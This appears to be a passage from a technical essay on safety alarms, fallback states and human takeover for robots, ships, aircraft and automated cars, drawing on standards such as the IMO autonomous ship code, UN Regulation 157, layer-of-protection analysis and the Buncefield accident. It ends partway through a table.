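With OpenVLA-OFT, acting on this monitor's alarms added the equivalent of 0.08 resets per completed task compared with ignoring them. A timer that stopped every unfinished run at step 168, with no sensor, added only 0.004. No monitor in the main tests was clearly better than never intervening. Responding to alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a reset reduced the increase by a factor of 3 to 13, but still gave no clear benefit.

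The monitors did well on the usual scores for detection and timing, passing 61 of 75 comparisons, but in none of the 15 comparisons of cost did they cost less than never intervening. When the team instead chose alarm limits to keep the cost low, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms in the final test.

Information can never make the best achievable result worse if the decision-maker is free to ignore it. The robot obeyed every alarm, so these losses don't contradict that rule. Stopping became more worthwhile as failures became more common. With the weakened controllers, one type of monitor did better than never intervening in three of six tests, and its largest advantage came where 34 percent of runs failed.

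The 2.0 to 3.3 percent figure can't be applied to a ship or an aircraft, because all 262 failures were runs that timed out, so nothing broke and nobody was hurt. Suppose each OpenVLA-OFT failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and an immediate stop prevented it. By the same formula, the limit would rise from 2.8 to about 13 percent. Damage equivalent to ten resets would raise it to about 56 percent.

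The experiment also used assumed costs and only one scripted recovery, and it did not involve real robots, wind or waves. It is good evidence that an alarm's worth depends on the action it triggers, but a weak basis for estimating how much any particular alarm is worth elsewhere.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, distinguishes between checking a robot's task before it moves and monitoring the robot while it moves. The survey describes interventions triggered by a robot's own uncertainty as immature, which fits the RESCUE results. If nobody can change a plan once it has started, the earlier check has to catch most of the problems.

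### Weather limits before the work starts

A warning that comes before the crew commits to a job can have value again, because they can act on it by declining the job. Suppose the invented ship's heading will be locked, but the crew may cancel the job after seeing the forecast. If they cancel 150 of the 1,000 jobs at a cost of one unit each, including nine of the ten that would have ended in a collision, the total cost is 350 units. That is much less than 2,000, but more than the 100 units for a crew that can turn during the job.

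Companies that tow, lift or install structures at sea make this kind of decision routinely. DNV publishes a widely applicable standard for such work, *Marine operations and marine warranty*, whose current edition is DNV (2023). NoDynamics' *DNV-ST-N001*, a consultancy's guide to the standard, gives the rule for a job with a weather limit:

highest permitted forecast = α × operational limit

The *alpha factor*, α, is a number below 1 that allows for errors in the forecast. In an example from *Interrupt Criteria for DP-operated Devices* (Kaasen and Ludvigsen, 2022), the crew can work in waves of up to 5 m and α is 0.8, so the work may go ahead only if the forecast is for waves of no more than 4 m.

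Applying the same factor to the invented ship's side-on wind limit of 20 m/s would give a forecast limit of 16 m/s. The real wind could then be 25 percent stronger than the forecast before the thrusters saturated. To allow for the loss of half the ship's thrust as well, the crew would need a forecast of no more than 11.3 m/s. In the example, the wind was already 10 m/s and would rise above 20, so with an accurate forecast the crew would not have started.

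A crew that can't stop a job partway needs a forecast that reaches further ahead. Kaasen and Ludvigsen define the relevant period as the time needed either to interrupt the work and make it safe or to carry out the whole operation, plus an allowance for delays. If the crew can make a 12-hour job safe within two hours, they can check the forecast repeatedly and look only a little over two hours ahead each time. If they can't interrupt it, they need a good forecast for all 12 hours and any delays. Forecasts are less accurate further ahead, so a job that can't be stopped generally needs a stricter weather limit at the start.

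Planners can also divide a long job into stages that each end in a safe condition, giving the crew another chance to use new information at each stage. The weather company DTN (2022) describes the alpha factor as a basis for deciding whether to continue past "the next Point of No Return".

### A probability instead of a single factor

A single alpha factor is the same for every heading, although the same forecast error can matter much more on one heading than on another. Gutsch, Ludvigsen and Solaas (2026), in *Operational Criteria for DP-operated Vessels*, a report for Norway's petroleum regulator, recommend using a *probability of success* instead. They simulate the ship many times in the same weather with different random waves and gusts, and calculate the share of runs in which it stays within all its limits.

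One of their examples is an accommodation vessel connected by a gangway to a production ship. With waves nine seconds apart, a wind of 10 m/s and a weak current, the results include:

| Direction of the waves | Wave height | Success | Success if the waves are 0.5 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onto the production ship's bow | 4.0 m | 97% | 84% |
| 30 degrees off the bow | 2.5 m | 97% | 58% |

Both jobs look equally safe in the forecast conditions, but half a metre of forecast error does much more damage in the second. A factor applied to wave height alone does not show this difference.

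These simulations also include failures that an alarm on thrust would miss. The gangway usually failed because it extended too far or tilted too steeply as the two vessels moved. Even in conditions where it almost always failed, the vessel rarely used more than about half its thrust. On a simulated drilling rig, by contrast, the thrusters were close to saturation when the rig reached its position limit.

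A go decision also has to allow for the largest movement during the job, not the typical one. In 100 simulated hours of unchanging 5 m waves, the forward-and-back position of Kaasen and Ludvigsen's rig had a standard deviation of about 1 m but a largest offset of 6.81 m. Planners sometimes use the most likely value for the largest movement, but Gutsch and colleagues point out that the real maximum exceeds it about 63 percent of the time under the statistical distribution usually assumed for such maxima. They recommend limits that the ship would rarely exceed, with stricter limits when exceeding them would have more serious consequences.

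Their working example requires a 90 percent probability of success, which they place at the low-consequence end of the scale. Each simulation covers one hour, so if the weather stayed the same and the hours were independent, a six-hour job would have only a 53 percent chance of finishing without exceeding a limit. A job whose plan cannot be changed should therefore have a success target for its whole duration.

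The simulated ship must also have the same freedom to choose its heading as the real one. Gutsch and colleagues list heading among the common reasons why predictions fail at sea, because a simulation may assume a favourable heading that the job doesn't allow. If a planner used the invented ship's bow-on limit of 40 m/s for a job that kept it side-on, the limit would be twice what the ship could withstand.

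### The take-off decision speed

Before a take-off run, the crew calculates a speed called *V1*. It is the highest speed at which the pilot can still decide to stop on the remaining runway, and the lowest at which the aircraft can continue the take-off after its most critical engine fails (AIN, 2024).

That wording can suggest that pilots may wait until V1 to decide. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the FAA dropped an old definition because of this misunderstanding, and that pilots must decide before V1. According to Bolt Flight, the current U.S. and European definitions make V1 the latest speed for the first stopping action, such as braking or reducing thrust. The calculation of V1 also assumes that the engine fails at least one second earlier.

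If V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots a second, an engine failure at 136 knots leaves the pilots one second to begin stopping. Drivers in the takeover experiments usually needed much longer, but they took about that long when they only had to brake at a red stop sign. Pilots may be able to react that fast because they have already agreed what to do and only have to recognise the failure.

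The training slides in ICAO's *Takeoff Safety* also list fewer reasons to stop at high speed than at low speed. At low speed, pilots should stop for a system failure, a burst tyre or an unusual noise. At high speed, they should stop only for an engine failure or a fire, or if the aircraft may be unable to fly. A tyre warning can therefore justify stopping early in the takeoff run but not a few seconds later. The pilot watching the instruments should finish calling out V1 as the aircraft reaches it, so that nobody decides to stop afterwards.

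Pilots have not always followed this rule. According to the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR (2010), the FAA and the industry began a joint study in 1989 after a series of accidents involving badly judged rejected take-offs. The study led to a training aid, whose aims include better go/no-go decisions (FAA *AC 120-62*, 1994). The ICAO slides class 82 percent of 97 accidents and incidents after rejected take-offs as avoidable. NLR found that pilots rarely reject a take-off above V1, but doing so can end in a serious accident.

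After V1, the pilots can no longer stop safely, but they still learn from an engine alarm how they will have to fly. They can rely on continuing because planners have already checked that the aircraft can take off from that runway with a failed engine. The crew of a ship that locks its heading has the same assurance only if planners have checked that the ship could hold position throughout the job after its worst-case failure, in weather somewhat worse than the forecast.

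## What should the system do if nobody takes over in time?

Designers have to work out and test in advance what the system will do if nobody responds to its alarm. The system may start this fallback without human approval.

The usual choices are to stop, hold position, retreat, disconnect from whatever the machine is attached to, or continue at reduced speed. Stopping works well for a factory robot but would be the worst choice for the invented ship. If the computer shut the thrusters down in a 20 m/s side wind, the wind's full 200 kN force would push the ship to the platform 30 m away in about 39 seconds. With the thrusters left at full power, the rising wind would take 2 minutes and 19 seconds to push it that far.

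### Switching to a simpler controller

Many designs keep the fallback in a separate controller. The main controller can be complicated, even a neural network that nobody fully understands. The backup does one thing and is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the backup while the backup can still work. Engineers call this a simplex architecture.

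When the system should switch to its backup depends on what the backup can do, which is usually less than a skilled person could. If the backup can turn the invented ship's bow into the wind in three minutes, as the crew can, the operator still has 90 seconds to take over after the alarm sounds at 60 percent thrust. A more cautious backup that took four minutes would have to start at minute six instead of minute seven. The alarm would then have to sound at 4:30, when the thrusters are at only 53 percent, to give the operator the same 90 seconds.

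In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried a similar arrangement on three AI driving systems that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. Their monitor predicts where the car and its neighbours will be over the next three seconds, and enlarges their outlines to allow for errors. When enough recent checks show a danger, a rule-based controller takes over. It sets the speed mainly from the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is closing, and can also steer around obstacles. The AI system gets control back only after an unbroken run of clear checks.

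In simulated traffic this prevented 64 percent of the safety violations. However, the team tuned the switching limits by trial on a small set of scenarios and did not prove them safe. The monitor also relies on cameras to see the road, so fog could mislead it and the AI system at the same time. One of the three dangers the monitor looks for is a car that has almost stopped for no good reason, because standing still in traffic can be dangerous.

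### When the trigger disables the fallback

A fallback has to withstand whatever triggered it. For the invented ship, some pairings work and others don't:

| Trigger | Fallback that fails with it | Fallback that might still work |
|---|---|---|
| Side wind near the thrust limit | Hold position | Turn the bow into the wind |
| Loss of all power | Turn the bow into the wind | Release the hose, drop an anchor |
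| All position sensors rejected | Hold position | Move slowly away on a compass heading |
| Lost radio link | Wait for instructions from shore | Any action the ship can carry out alone |

The actions in the last column also have weaknesses. An anchor may drag in a gale, and the crew may not be allowed to drop one near pipelines. Releasing the hose prevents a spill but leaves the ship drifting.

The fallback must also cope with conditions getting worse after it starts. While the invented ship turns its bow to the wind, the wind rises from 17 to 20 m/s. Once turned, the ship can hold position in winds of up to 40 m/s, or 28 m/s if it loses half its thrusters. In the same rising wind, a fallback that only just worked at the moment of switching would fail within minutes.

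### The 2026 ship code

The International Maritime Organization adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. It builds on the same idea of a prepared second state. The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Four of its terms describe how a ship gets into increasingly serious trouble:

| Term | Meaning in the code | Example on the invented ship |
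|---|---|---|
| Operational envelope | The ship's capabilities and limitations, including weather limits | Side wind up to 17 m/s |
| Degraded state | A departure from normal that could lead to a fallback | One of several wind sensors fails |
| Fallback state | A predefined state for a ship that can't stay inside its envelope | Bow to the wind, clear of the platform |
| Contingency plan | The response when the ship goes beyond its fallback states | Clear the deck and call a tug |

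Under the code, a ship is in an "unsafe state" if it is outside its envelope, has not reached a fallback state, and is in a situation that could directly cause an accident.

The hypothetical ship's operating envelope has to end at a wind speed of 17 m/s, even though its thrusters don't saturate until 20 m/s, because above 17 m/s it can't start its turn in time.

IMO wants owners to assess the risk of each fallback state and to be able to test how the ship enters and recovers from it. Depending on that assessment, a ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. The machinery should support these states even without a radio link, and the ship should be able to anchor automatically or by remote control while in one.

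Under the code, the navigation system should also not be able to use or modify a voyage plan until the master has approved it. If conditions require a deviation, the system should alert the master. The system may still steer to avoid a collision, and it may enter a fallback that the authorities accepted when they approved the ship. Because the fallback is approved in advance, the system can use it even if the master is asleep or out of contact.

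IMO says people on board or ashore should get "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control, but it doesn't specify how many minutes that means. A shipowner could call 30 seconds ample, and the authority approving the ship would have to decide whether the evidence supported that. IMO also expects operators to be always "able and prepared" to take over without risk to the task, which is hard to reconcile with experimental findings on distracted people.

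The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is still voluntary. IMO (2026) plans to gather experience with it before drafting a mandatory version, which it expects to adopt by 1 July 2030 and bring into force on 1 January 2032.

### What the code expects of alarms

The chapter on alert management addresses several problems that dynamic positioning crews have had with alarm floods. Where practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert. The message should let the operator understand the consequences and choose a response. According to Porathe, the crew of the Viking Sky lacked this kind of information. A sound should lead the operator to the screen where they can deal with the problem, and the master should receive alerts at all times.

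Ships should raise an alert when they enter a fallback state or recognise that they need to. They should raise another if they leave their operating envelope and can't reach a fallback state, because somebody then has to start a contingency plan. They should also raise an alert when they lose redundancy or when a critical system is about to exceed the conditions it was designed for. This last provision allows an alarm based on a shrinking thrust margin, before anything has broken or moved.

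When one supervisor oversees several ships, the screen should sort alerts by ship and let the supervisor pass some ships to a colleague. IMO also wants any abnormal situation that affects more than one ship to be classed as an alarm. That would cover a storm that reaches six ships at once, but it would not ensure that a second supervisor is available.

The chapter gives no minimum lead time and no limit on unnecessary alerts. Its principle of keeping high-priority alerts few conflicts with early warning, and a designer has to balance the two for each ship. The fire chapter is more specific about what should happen when the operator doesn't respond. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second one should sound automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship.

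### Ten seconds in a car

The rules for automated cars set numerical requirements for the handover. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from 2023.

When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a *transition demand* and keeps driving. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It slows to a standstill in its lane, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

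For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, the takeover demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m in the ten seconds before it starts braking and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s², so the demand must come at least 524 m ahead. This distance doesn't depend on how quickly the driver responds. A driver who needs 25.7 seconds, like the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, would find the car already stopped.

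Stopping is a fallback that suits most situations for a car, because a stationary car stays where it is, although it may be hit from behind. Ships often have no single fallback that suits most situations. The ship code reasonably leaves the number out, since it would need a different one for every combination of ship, task and weather.

The UN's vehicle forum has also worked on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with adoption planned for June 2026. It is meant to include vehicles with no driver to respond to a transition demand. In the widely used SAE levels of automation, as Wang and colleagues describe them, the system itself has to provide the fallback from Level 4 upwards.

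### Waiting for a gust to pass

Experiments with small aircraft give some idea of which fallback works better in wind. Goldschmid and Ahmad (2025), in *Autonomous Docking of Multi-Rotor UAVs on Blimps under the Influence of Wind Gusts*, simulated a drone docking underneath a moving blimp. A gust can leave a blimp swinging for a long time, and the drone's propellers can damage its soft hull. The drone therefore treats the space around the blimp as a no-fly zone, except for a cone-shaped corridor leading up to the docking port.

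A neural network predicts how the blimp will move. If the prediction shows its speed changing by more than a set amount in the next few seconds, the drone concludes that a gust has hit. The researchers compared three responses:

- The drone continues its approach.
- It aborts. The corridor closes, the avoidance software pushes the drone out, and it tries again once the blimp has settled.
- It flies to a safe position, calculated from the blimp's predicted path, and starts again from there.

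They tested each response on the same ten gusts, which peaked at 4 m/s and came from different directions. They repeated the test with a cruder prediction, in which the blimp keeps its current speed.

| Prediction | Response to the gust | Docked safely | Average time (s) | Slowest (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | Continue | 8 of 10 | 53 | 92 |
| Constant speed | Abort | 10 of 10 | 60 | 134 |
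| Constant speed | Safe position | 10 of 10 | 57 | 78 |
| Neural network | Continue | 10 of 10 | 35 | 46 |
| Neural network | Abort | 10 of 10 | 46 | 109 |
| Neural network | Safe position | 10 of 10 | 39 | 55 |

Drones that used the safe position took only slightly less time on average than drones that aborted, and with ten gusts that difference could be chance. The gap between the slowest attempts was much larger. An aborting drone goes wherever the avoidance software pushes it, which is sometimes a poor place to start again, while a drone at the safe position has a clear path back. An extra minute could matter for a drone with a small battery.

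Continuing was the fastest response when the prediction was good, but it caused collisions with the no-fly zone when the prediction was crude. Goldschmid and Ahmad still preferred the safe position because closing the corridor adds protection. That seems right, since ten successes are weak evidence of safety. A method that fails one time in four would still succeed in all ten trials about 6 percent of the time.

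A safe waiting position is not enough by itself. When the researchers switched off collision avoidance but kept the safe position, the drone docked in one of ten trials, and they attributed that success to luck.

They then flew a real drone three times, using only the safe position, and it met the docking conditions after 31, 42 and 32 seconds. The blimp was a recording from the simulator, so its gust could not push the real drone. The flights show that the software can steer a real aircraft around a swinging target, but not what happens when the same gust also hits the waiting aircraft.

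### A fallback that reads the scene

Christensen and colleagues tested a fallback for dangers that a ship's usual sensors can detect but not interpret. One example is the flag that warns of divers in the water, which ordinary collision-avoidance software treats as a small object that the ship can pass closely.

Their system works on a small research vessel in a sheltered harbour. After an alarm, it takes one camera image and draws up to 15 short, numbered paths that stay on open water. A vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, picks either one of the paths or holding position. If the model gives no valid answer, or no path is clear, the vessel holds position. The vessel follows a chosen path at one knot, without changing the voyage plan, until the alarm clears or the remote operator takes over with a joystick.

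The team ran the whole chain five times with a diver flag, but raised the alarm by hand, so these runs did not test detection. The model took about 30 seconds to respond. In the run that Christensen and colleagues describe in detail, the model chose a slow path up the middle of the channel, away from the flag. The operator then took control and docked the vessel.

A 30-second delay is tolerable for a vessel that starts from rest, as the team's did, but a ship at 18 knots would travel about 280 m in that time. In the team's tests on still images, faster models responded in six or seven seconds but made slightly worse choices.

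Those tests covered 40 harbour scenes with divers, people overboard, fires or warning signs, some of them edited into real photographs. At least eleven people judged which actions were acceptable in each scene. The best model picked an acceptable action in 68 percent of scenes, compared with 45 percent for always holding position. With so few scenes, the true gap could be much smaller. In more than half the scenes, the judges did not agree that holding position was acceptable, which matters for anyone who treats it as a safe default.

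The model made unacceptable choices 32 percent of the time, which is a high rate for a safety function, though the prepared paths kept the vessel off the shore. The harbour was also calm enough for the vessel to hold position whenever it needed to, which a ship with saturated thrusters can't do.

### Who should be the last safeguard?

Under IMO's code, every ship has a human master who is responsible for it in all modes of operation and should be able to intervene when necessary. The best argument for this is that designers can prepare fallbacks only for situations they have thought of. A person can notice that the prepared action is wrong, perhaps because a fishing boat has anchored where the ship would retreat. Researchers make the same choice when their own equipment is at risk. Goldschmid and Ahmad replaced one of their controllers before the real flights because a human pilot could not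 override it, which they considered too unsafe.

The opposing view is that a safeguard must work every time, and people sometimes answer late or not at all. The radio link may be down, or five other ships in the same storm may be ahead in the queue for an operator. If the system can reach a safe state on its own, safety doesn't depend on how quickly someone takes over. But it needs a fallback that works in the current conditions, and there may not be one for a ship held side-on to a gale by a pipe or a crane load.

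The adopted ship code requires people to be able to take over, but it does not reserve recovery for them. It defines the fallback response as entering a fallback state, staying in it safely and eventually recovering from it. An owner could therefore let the ship return to normal operation by itself, if the authorities accepted the risk assessment. Christensen and colleagues took the 2024 draft to rule out fully autonomous recovery, which the adopted text does not do.

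A fallback makes the ship safer than a standby officer alone, but how much safer depends on whether the same weather disables both. Suppose standby officers have eight minutes to take over, so that about 5 percent of takeovers come too late. If the fallback handles nine in ten of those cases, the share of emergencies that go unanswered falls to 0.5 percent. If the gale that delays the officer also makes the fallback fail half the time, the share is 2.5 percent.

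It is harder to decide whether the officer or the system should have control when both act. IMO wants a simple override that gives the officer control immediately. On the invented ship, an officer who reaches the console at minute eight finds the bow a third of the way round and the automatic turn going well. If the officer sees only a ship swinging off its heading and steers it back, there isn't enough time left to turn again before the thrusters saturate. Air France 447 was also flying normally until a pilot's first inputs. It is probably better to keep the override immediate and have the screen show what the ship is doing, why, and when the turn will be complete. Delaying the override could prevent the officer's mistake, but it would also block an officer who has seen the fishing boat.

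## When can alarm timing support a claim that the system is safe?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A well-timed alarm can be part of that argument if the owner can also show that people will respond correctly and that their response will work in the conditions that set off the alarm. Even then, engineers at chemical plants usually assume that an alarm prevents no more than nine in ten of the accidents it guards against.

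### How a plant credits an alarm

Engineers in process plants estimate how often an accident would happen without safeguards, and then what share of those accidents each safeguard would stop. This method is called *layer of protection analysis*, and each safeguard they count is a *protection layer*. *Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands) gives the example of a hazard expected once in 10,000 years at a plant whose target is once in 100,000 years. The plant needs a layer that fails no more than one time in ten when called on, which means its *probability of failure on demand* is at most 0.1 and it reduces the risk at least tenfold.

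An alarm can count as a layer of protection, and the safety credit covers the operator's response as well as the signal. The International Society of Automation's alarm standard, ISA-18.2, defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". The Process Safety Leadership Group, a British body formed after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, lists four elements of the layer in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*: the sensor, the device that announces the alarm, the operator, and the valve or other equipment that makes the plant safe. All four must be separate from the cause of the emergency and from the other layers. If they aren't, the group's simplest advice is to claim no safety credit for the alarm.

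The *process safety time* is the time between the start of a problem and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. For automatic shutdowns, PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a refining trade publication, divides it into the time before the shutdown triggers and the time left for the shutdown to work. The *allowable response time* is the equivalent of lead time for an alarm. For the invented ship in the rising wind, the process safety time is ten minutes, and the alarm at 60 percent thrust leaves an allowable response time of 90 seconds.

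The leadership group shows how to turn such times into an alarm setting. Petrol flows into a tank 20 m high at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. An automatic shutdown needs two minutes to stop the flow, during which the level rises 8 cm, so the shutdown triggers at 19.92 m. The operator gets five minutes before that, during which the level rises another 20 cm, so the alarm sounds at 19.72 m. The calculation is straightforward because the pipeline has a maximum flow, but wind has no such maximum, so the ship's designer has to estimate how fast it can rise.

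An alarm and the operator's response to it can usually be credited with reducing risk by no more than a factor of ten. The leadership group allows a failure probability no lower than 0.1 unless the whole alarm function, including the operator, meets IEC 61511, the stricter standard for automatic safety systems. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, sets the same limit. To claim a larger reduction, the owner must have specialists estimate how often the operator will fail to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response or carry it out.

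*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), a conference abstract, reports that some companies give alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others allow a hundredfold reduction. Fialkowski and colleagues think a simple, separate alarm, such as a light outside a shed that may contain deadly gas, can reduce risk a hundredfold, but that this is hard to achieve in practice.

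They also say it may not be appropriate to claim any credit if an operator gets more than 12 alarms an hour on average, if more than 5 percent of the operator's time is spent with over ten alarms arriving in ten minutes, or if nobody measures the alarm rate. They expect the response to fall towards zero as the share of false alarms approaches half. On the ship, nine in ten alarms at 60 percent thrust lead to nothing. Those alarms are accurate, and the plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest that operators who can check an alarm will keep responding. But an owner who claims credit for this alarm would have to show that its own crews keep responding to it.

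### Time available and time required

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starts from time instead of probability. Its *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire* (NUREG-1852, 2007) explains how to judge whether reactor operators who would have to work valves by hand during a fire could do so. It compares the *time available*, from the first sign that they need to act until harm occurs, with the *time required* to diagnose the problem, fetch equipment, walk to the valve, operate it and check the result.

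An action is *feasible* if a crew can complete it in the time available. It is *reliable* if different crews can do so repeatedly in varying conditions. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

A demonstration usually leaves out things that slow people down in a real fire, such as smoke, noise, a locked door or a stiff handwheel. The NRC therefore looks for extra time. An expert panel suggested allowing twice the demonstrated time, but the NRC offers this as an illustration and does not require it.

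Suppose that in a drill, the ship's operator starts the turn 30 seconds after the alarm. The turn takes three minutes, so the total time required is three and a half minutes. Doubling that gives seven minutes, so the alarm would have to sound at minute three, when the wind is 13 m/s and thrust is at 42 percent. The alarm at 60 percent thrust would pass the feasibility test but fail this reliability test.

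Later guidance, NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), accepts a margin equal to the longest time needed to recover from any single credible mistake. Reviewers look more closely when the margin is less than 30 minutes, as it would be in every example on the ship. If the crew can't perform the action reliably, the owner should consider automating it.

*Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) points out that lead time and takeover time both vary, and that comparing single values can hide the risk. If the lead time is always eight minutes, 5 percent of the hypothetical standby officers' takeovers come too late. If eight minutes is only the median, and the lead time is four minutes or less in one gale in twenty, about 9 percent come too late, assuming that both times are lognormally distributed and independent.

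Acting in time is also different from acting correctly. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes the NRC's newer method, which has separate terms for the two. According to a summary by the NRC, one term is the probability that time runs out, and the other is the probability of a mental error such as a wrong diagnosis. The crew of Air France 447 took over within seconds, so their failure would belong in the second term.

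### Multiplying the links

The chain from load to effective action reduces to four links for this purpose. The alarm sounds, it sounds in time, the person acts correctly, and the action works. With invented but respectable values for the ship, the chance of preventing the collision is:

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.85

The alarm therefore fails in about 15% of emergencies and reduces the risk 6.6-fold. Tenfold credit requires a failure rate of at most 10%, so each of the last three links would have to work about 97% of the time. A hundredfold reduction would be impossible without a better alarm, because failures to sound would alone use up the 1% allowance.

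If the plan is wholly fixed, no action can work, so the last value is zero and so is the product, however good the other three links are. The alarm cannot prevent the harm in any emergency and gets no credit.

The last value depends on which harm the claim is about. If the ship's heading is locked, the value is zero for the collision but could still be 0.95 for injuries if the crew have time to clear the deck.

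### When one storm affects every link

Multiplying is correct as long as each value describes the emergency concerned and assumes that the earlier links held. In practice, the values often come from separate tests in moderate weather, and a bad storm can lower all of them:

| Link | Moderate weather | Bad storm | What the storm might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds | 0.99 | 0.90 | Blind the sensors |
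| It sounds in time | 0.95 | 0.80 | Raise the load faster |
| The person acts correctly | 0.95 | 0.80 | Set off a flood of other alarms |
| The action works | 0.95 | 0.80 | Push harder on the hull during the turn |
| All four | 0.85 | 0.46 | |

If half of the emergencies happen in bad storms, the alarm fails in about 35 percent of all emergencies and reduces risk less than threefold, instead of 6.6-fold. The storm values are invented, but the direction of the change is realistic. The exida consultancy paper *Use Alarm Management to Make Your Plant Safer* notes that safety-critical alarms are most likely during major upsets. Fialkowski and colleagues reproduce typical failure probabilities from IEC 61511, which are 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm but 0.5 to 1.0 for a person under stress. If the ship's operator acted correctly only half the time, the alarm would fail in 55 percent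 of emergencies even if the other links kept their moderate-weather values.

A chain is not necessarily weaker because its links fail together. Suppose the 0.95 values are true averages over all emergencies, and the same 5 percent of storms break all three links. The chain fails only about 6 percent of the time, because a storm that breaks all three links causes one collision. Shared causes are more harmful when the owner relies on a second safeguard, as in the earlier example of a gale that delays the standby officer and also weakens the fallback.

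Two alerts to the same person do not count as two independent safeguards. An operator who ignores the first alert because it is usually unnecessary may well ignore the next one too. NRC guidance on such cases has analysts check whether one human failure makes another more likely before they multiply the probabilities.

A radio link is another shared cause of failure when the supervisor of an uncrewed ship is ashore, because the alarm and the supervisor's commands both depend on it. If storms cut the link in one emergency in ten, that alone uses up the 0.1 probability of failure allowed for tenfold credit, before counting late answers when several ships raise alarms at once. After Buncefield, investigators recommended that a fuel depot should have ultimate control over the filling of its own tanks. According to *WG1 Proposals*, from the pipeline operators' association UKOPA, the same recommendation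 called for the depot to be able to stop a delivery safely without depending on a remote party or on communications.

### When the controller raises its own alarm

An alarm that uses the same measurement as the controller can fail at the same time as the controller. At Buncefield, a tank was filling with petrol on the night of 10 December 2005. At 03:05 its level gauge stuck, although the level kept rising. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account of the causes, the gauge had three alarms at successively higher levels. None could sound because the reading stayed below all three. The control room staff habitually relied on alarms, so the silence did not worry them.

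A separate switch should have detected the high level, sounded a final alarm and closed the valves. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the contractors who installed it seem to have thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering. They left the padlock off, so the switch did not work. Petrol began to overflow at 05:37, two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. The vapour exploded shortly after 06:01, injuring more than 40 people.

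The three gauge alarms shared a sensor, so they would have counted as one layer of protection at most. The switch was designed to be independent of the gauge, but poor maintenance and oversight had left both unreliable. The gauge had been sticking intermittently since August, and neither the site's managers nor the contractors dealt with it effectively. Having separate sensors is weak evidence that two systems are independent if the same organisation neglects both systems.

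On a dynamically positioned ship, the computer that holds the ship against the wind usually also estimates the load and raises the alarm. This may be good enough if the wind rises while every component works, because the computer is not the cause of the emergency. But if a faulty sensor makes the computer underestimate the load, the alarm may come late because it depends on the same estimate. A separate monitor with its own wind sensor and thruster power measurement would be safer. It could also check that readings change when they should, which would have exposed the stuck gauge at Buncefield.

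The process standard limits what an owner can claim when the alarm and the controller share a system. Analysts may not assume that an ordinary control system causes a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Fialkowski and colleagues interpret this to mean that an owner can claim at most about a tenfold reduction in risk from an alarm raised through that system.

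The leadership group also rules out any response that uses equipment the analysis assumes has failed. For example, if the emergency starts with the loss of a thruster, the owner must show that the ship can turn without it.

### Evidence for each link

Each of the four values needs its own evidence, from conditions close to the emergency:

| Link | Evidence needed | Weak substitute |
|---|---|---|
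| The alarm sounds | Tests that feed rising loads and sensor faults into the real system | A test of the horn |
| It sounds in time | Records of how fast the load has grown at similar sites, and the full spread of takeover times | An average takeover time |
| The person acts correctly | Trials with ordinary operators who have other work and don't expect the alarm | A rehearsed demonstration by one crew |
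| The action works | Turns in strong wind in open water, or a simulation checked against them | A turn in calm weather |

Under the NRC's 2016 guidance, all the crews should take part in the human trials, on a simulator that reproduces the plant in real time, normally with the minimum staff that the plant's technical specifications require. They may use only the alarms and controls that would still work during the event. A different team should check the first estimate of the time required, so that the people who made the assumptions don't also approve them. The 2007 guidance also says crews should repeat demonstrations of complicated actions, partly because an action that was once fast enough can become too slow after the plant changes.

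To be 95 percent confident that a link holds at least 95 times in 100, a team needs 59 trials without a failure, or 93 trials with one failure. Showing that the alarm works at least 99 times in 100, at the same confidence level, takes 299 trials without a failure, which is practical when testing software but hardly when testing people. Many takeover experiments have about 20 participants, so even a perfect result couldn't support the 0.95 in the ship's chain.

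Most of this evidence will not include rare, fast storms. An owner can therefore limit the safety claim to the range of loads tested and stop work before environmental loads exceed that range.

### A model safety case

Suppose the owner of the invented ship wants to show that it will hit the platform on no more than one job in 100,000. Without safeguards, ten jobs in 1,000 would end in a collision, as before, or 1,000 in 100,000. A weather limit prevents nine in ten of these by cancelling jobs. The alarm and the crew then prevent 85 percent of the rest. If the crew do not begin the right turn in time, the computer turns the ship, which works nine times in ten. Collisions per 100,000 jobs are:

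| After adding | Safeguards treated as independent | Allowing for shared thrusters | Heading locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
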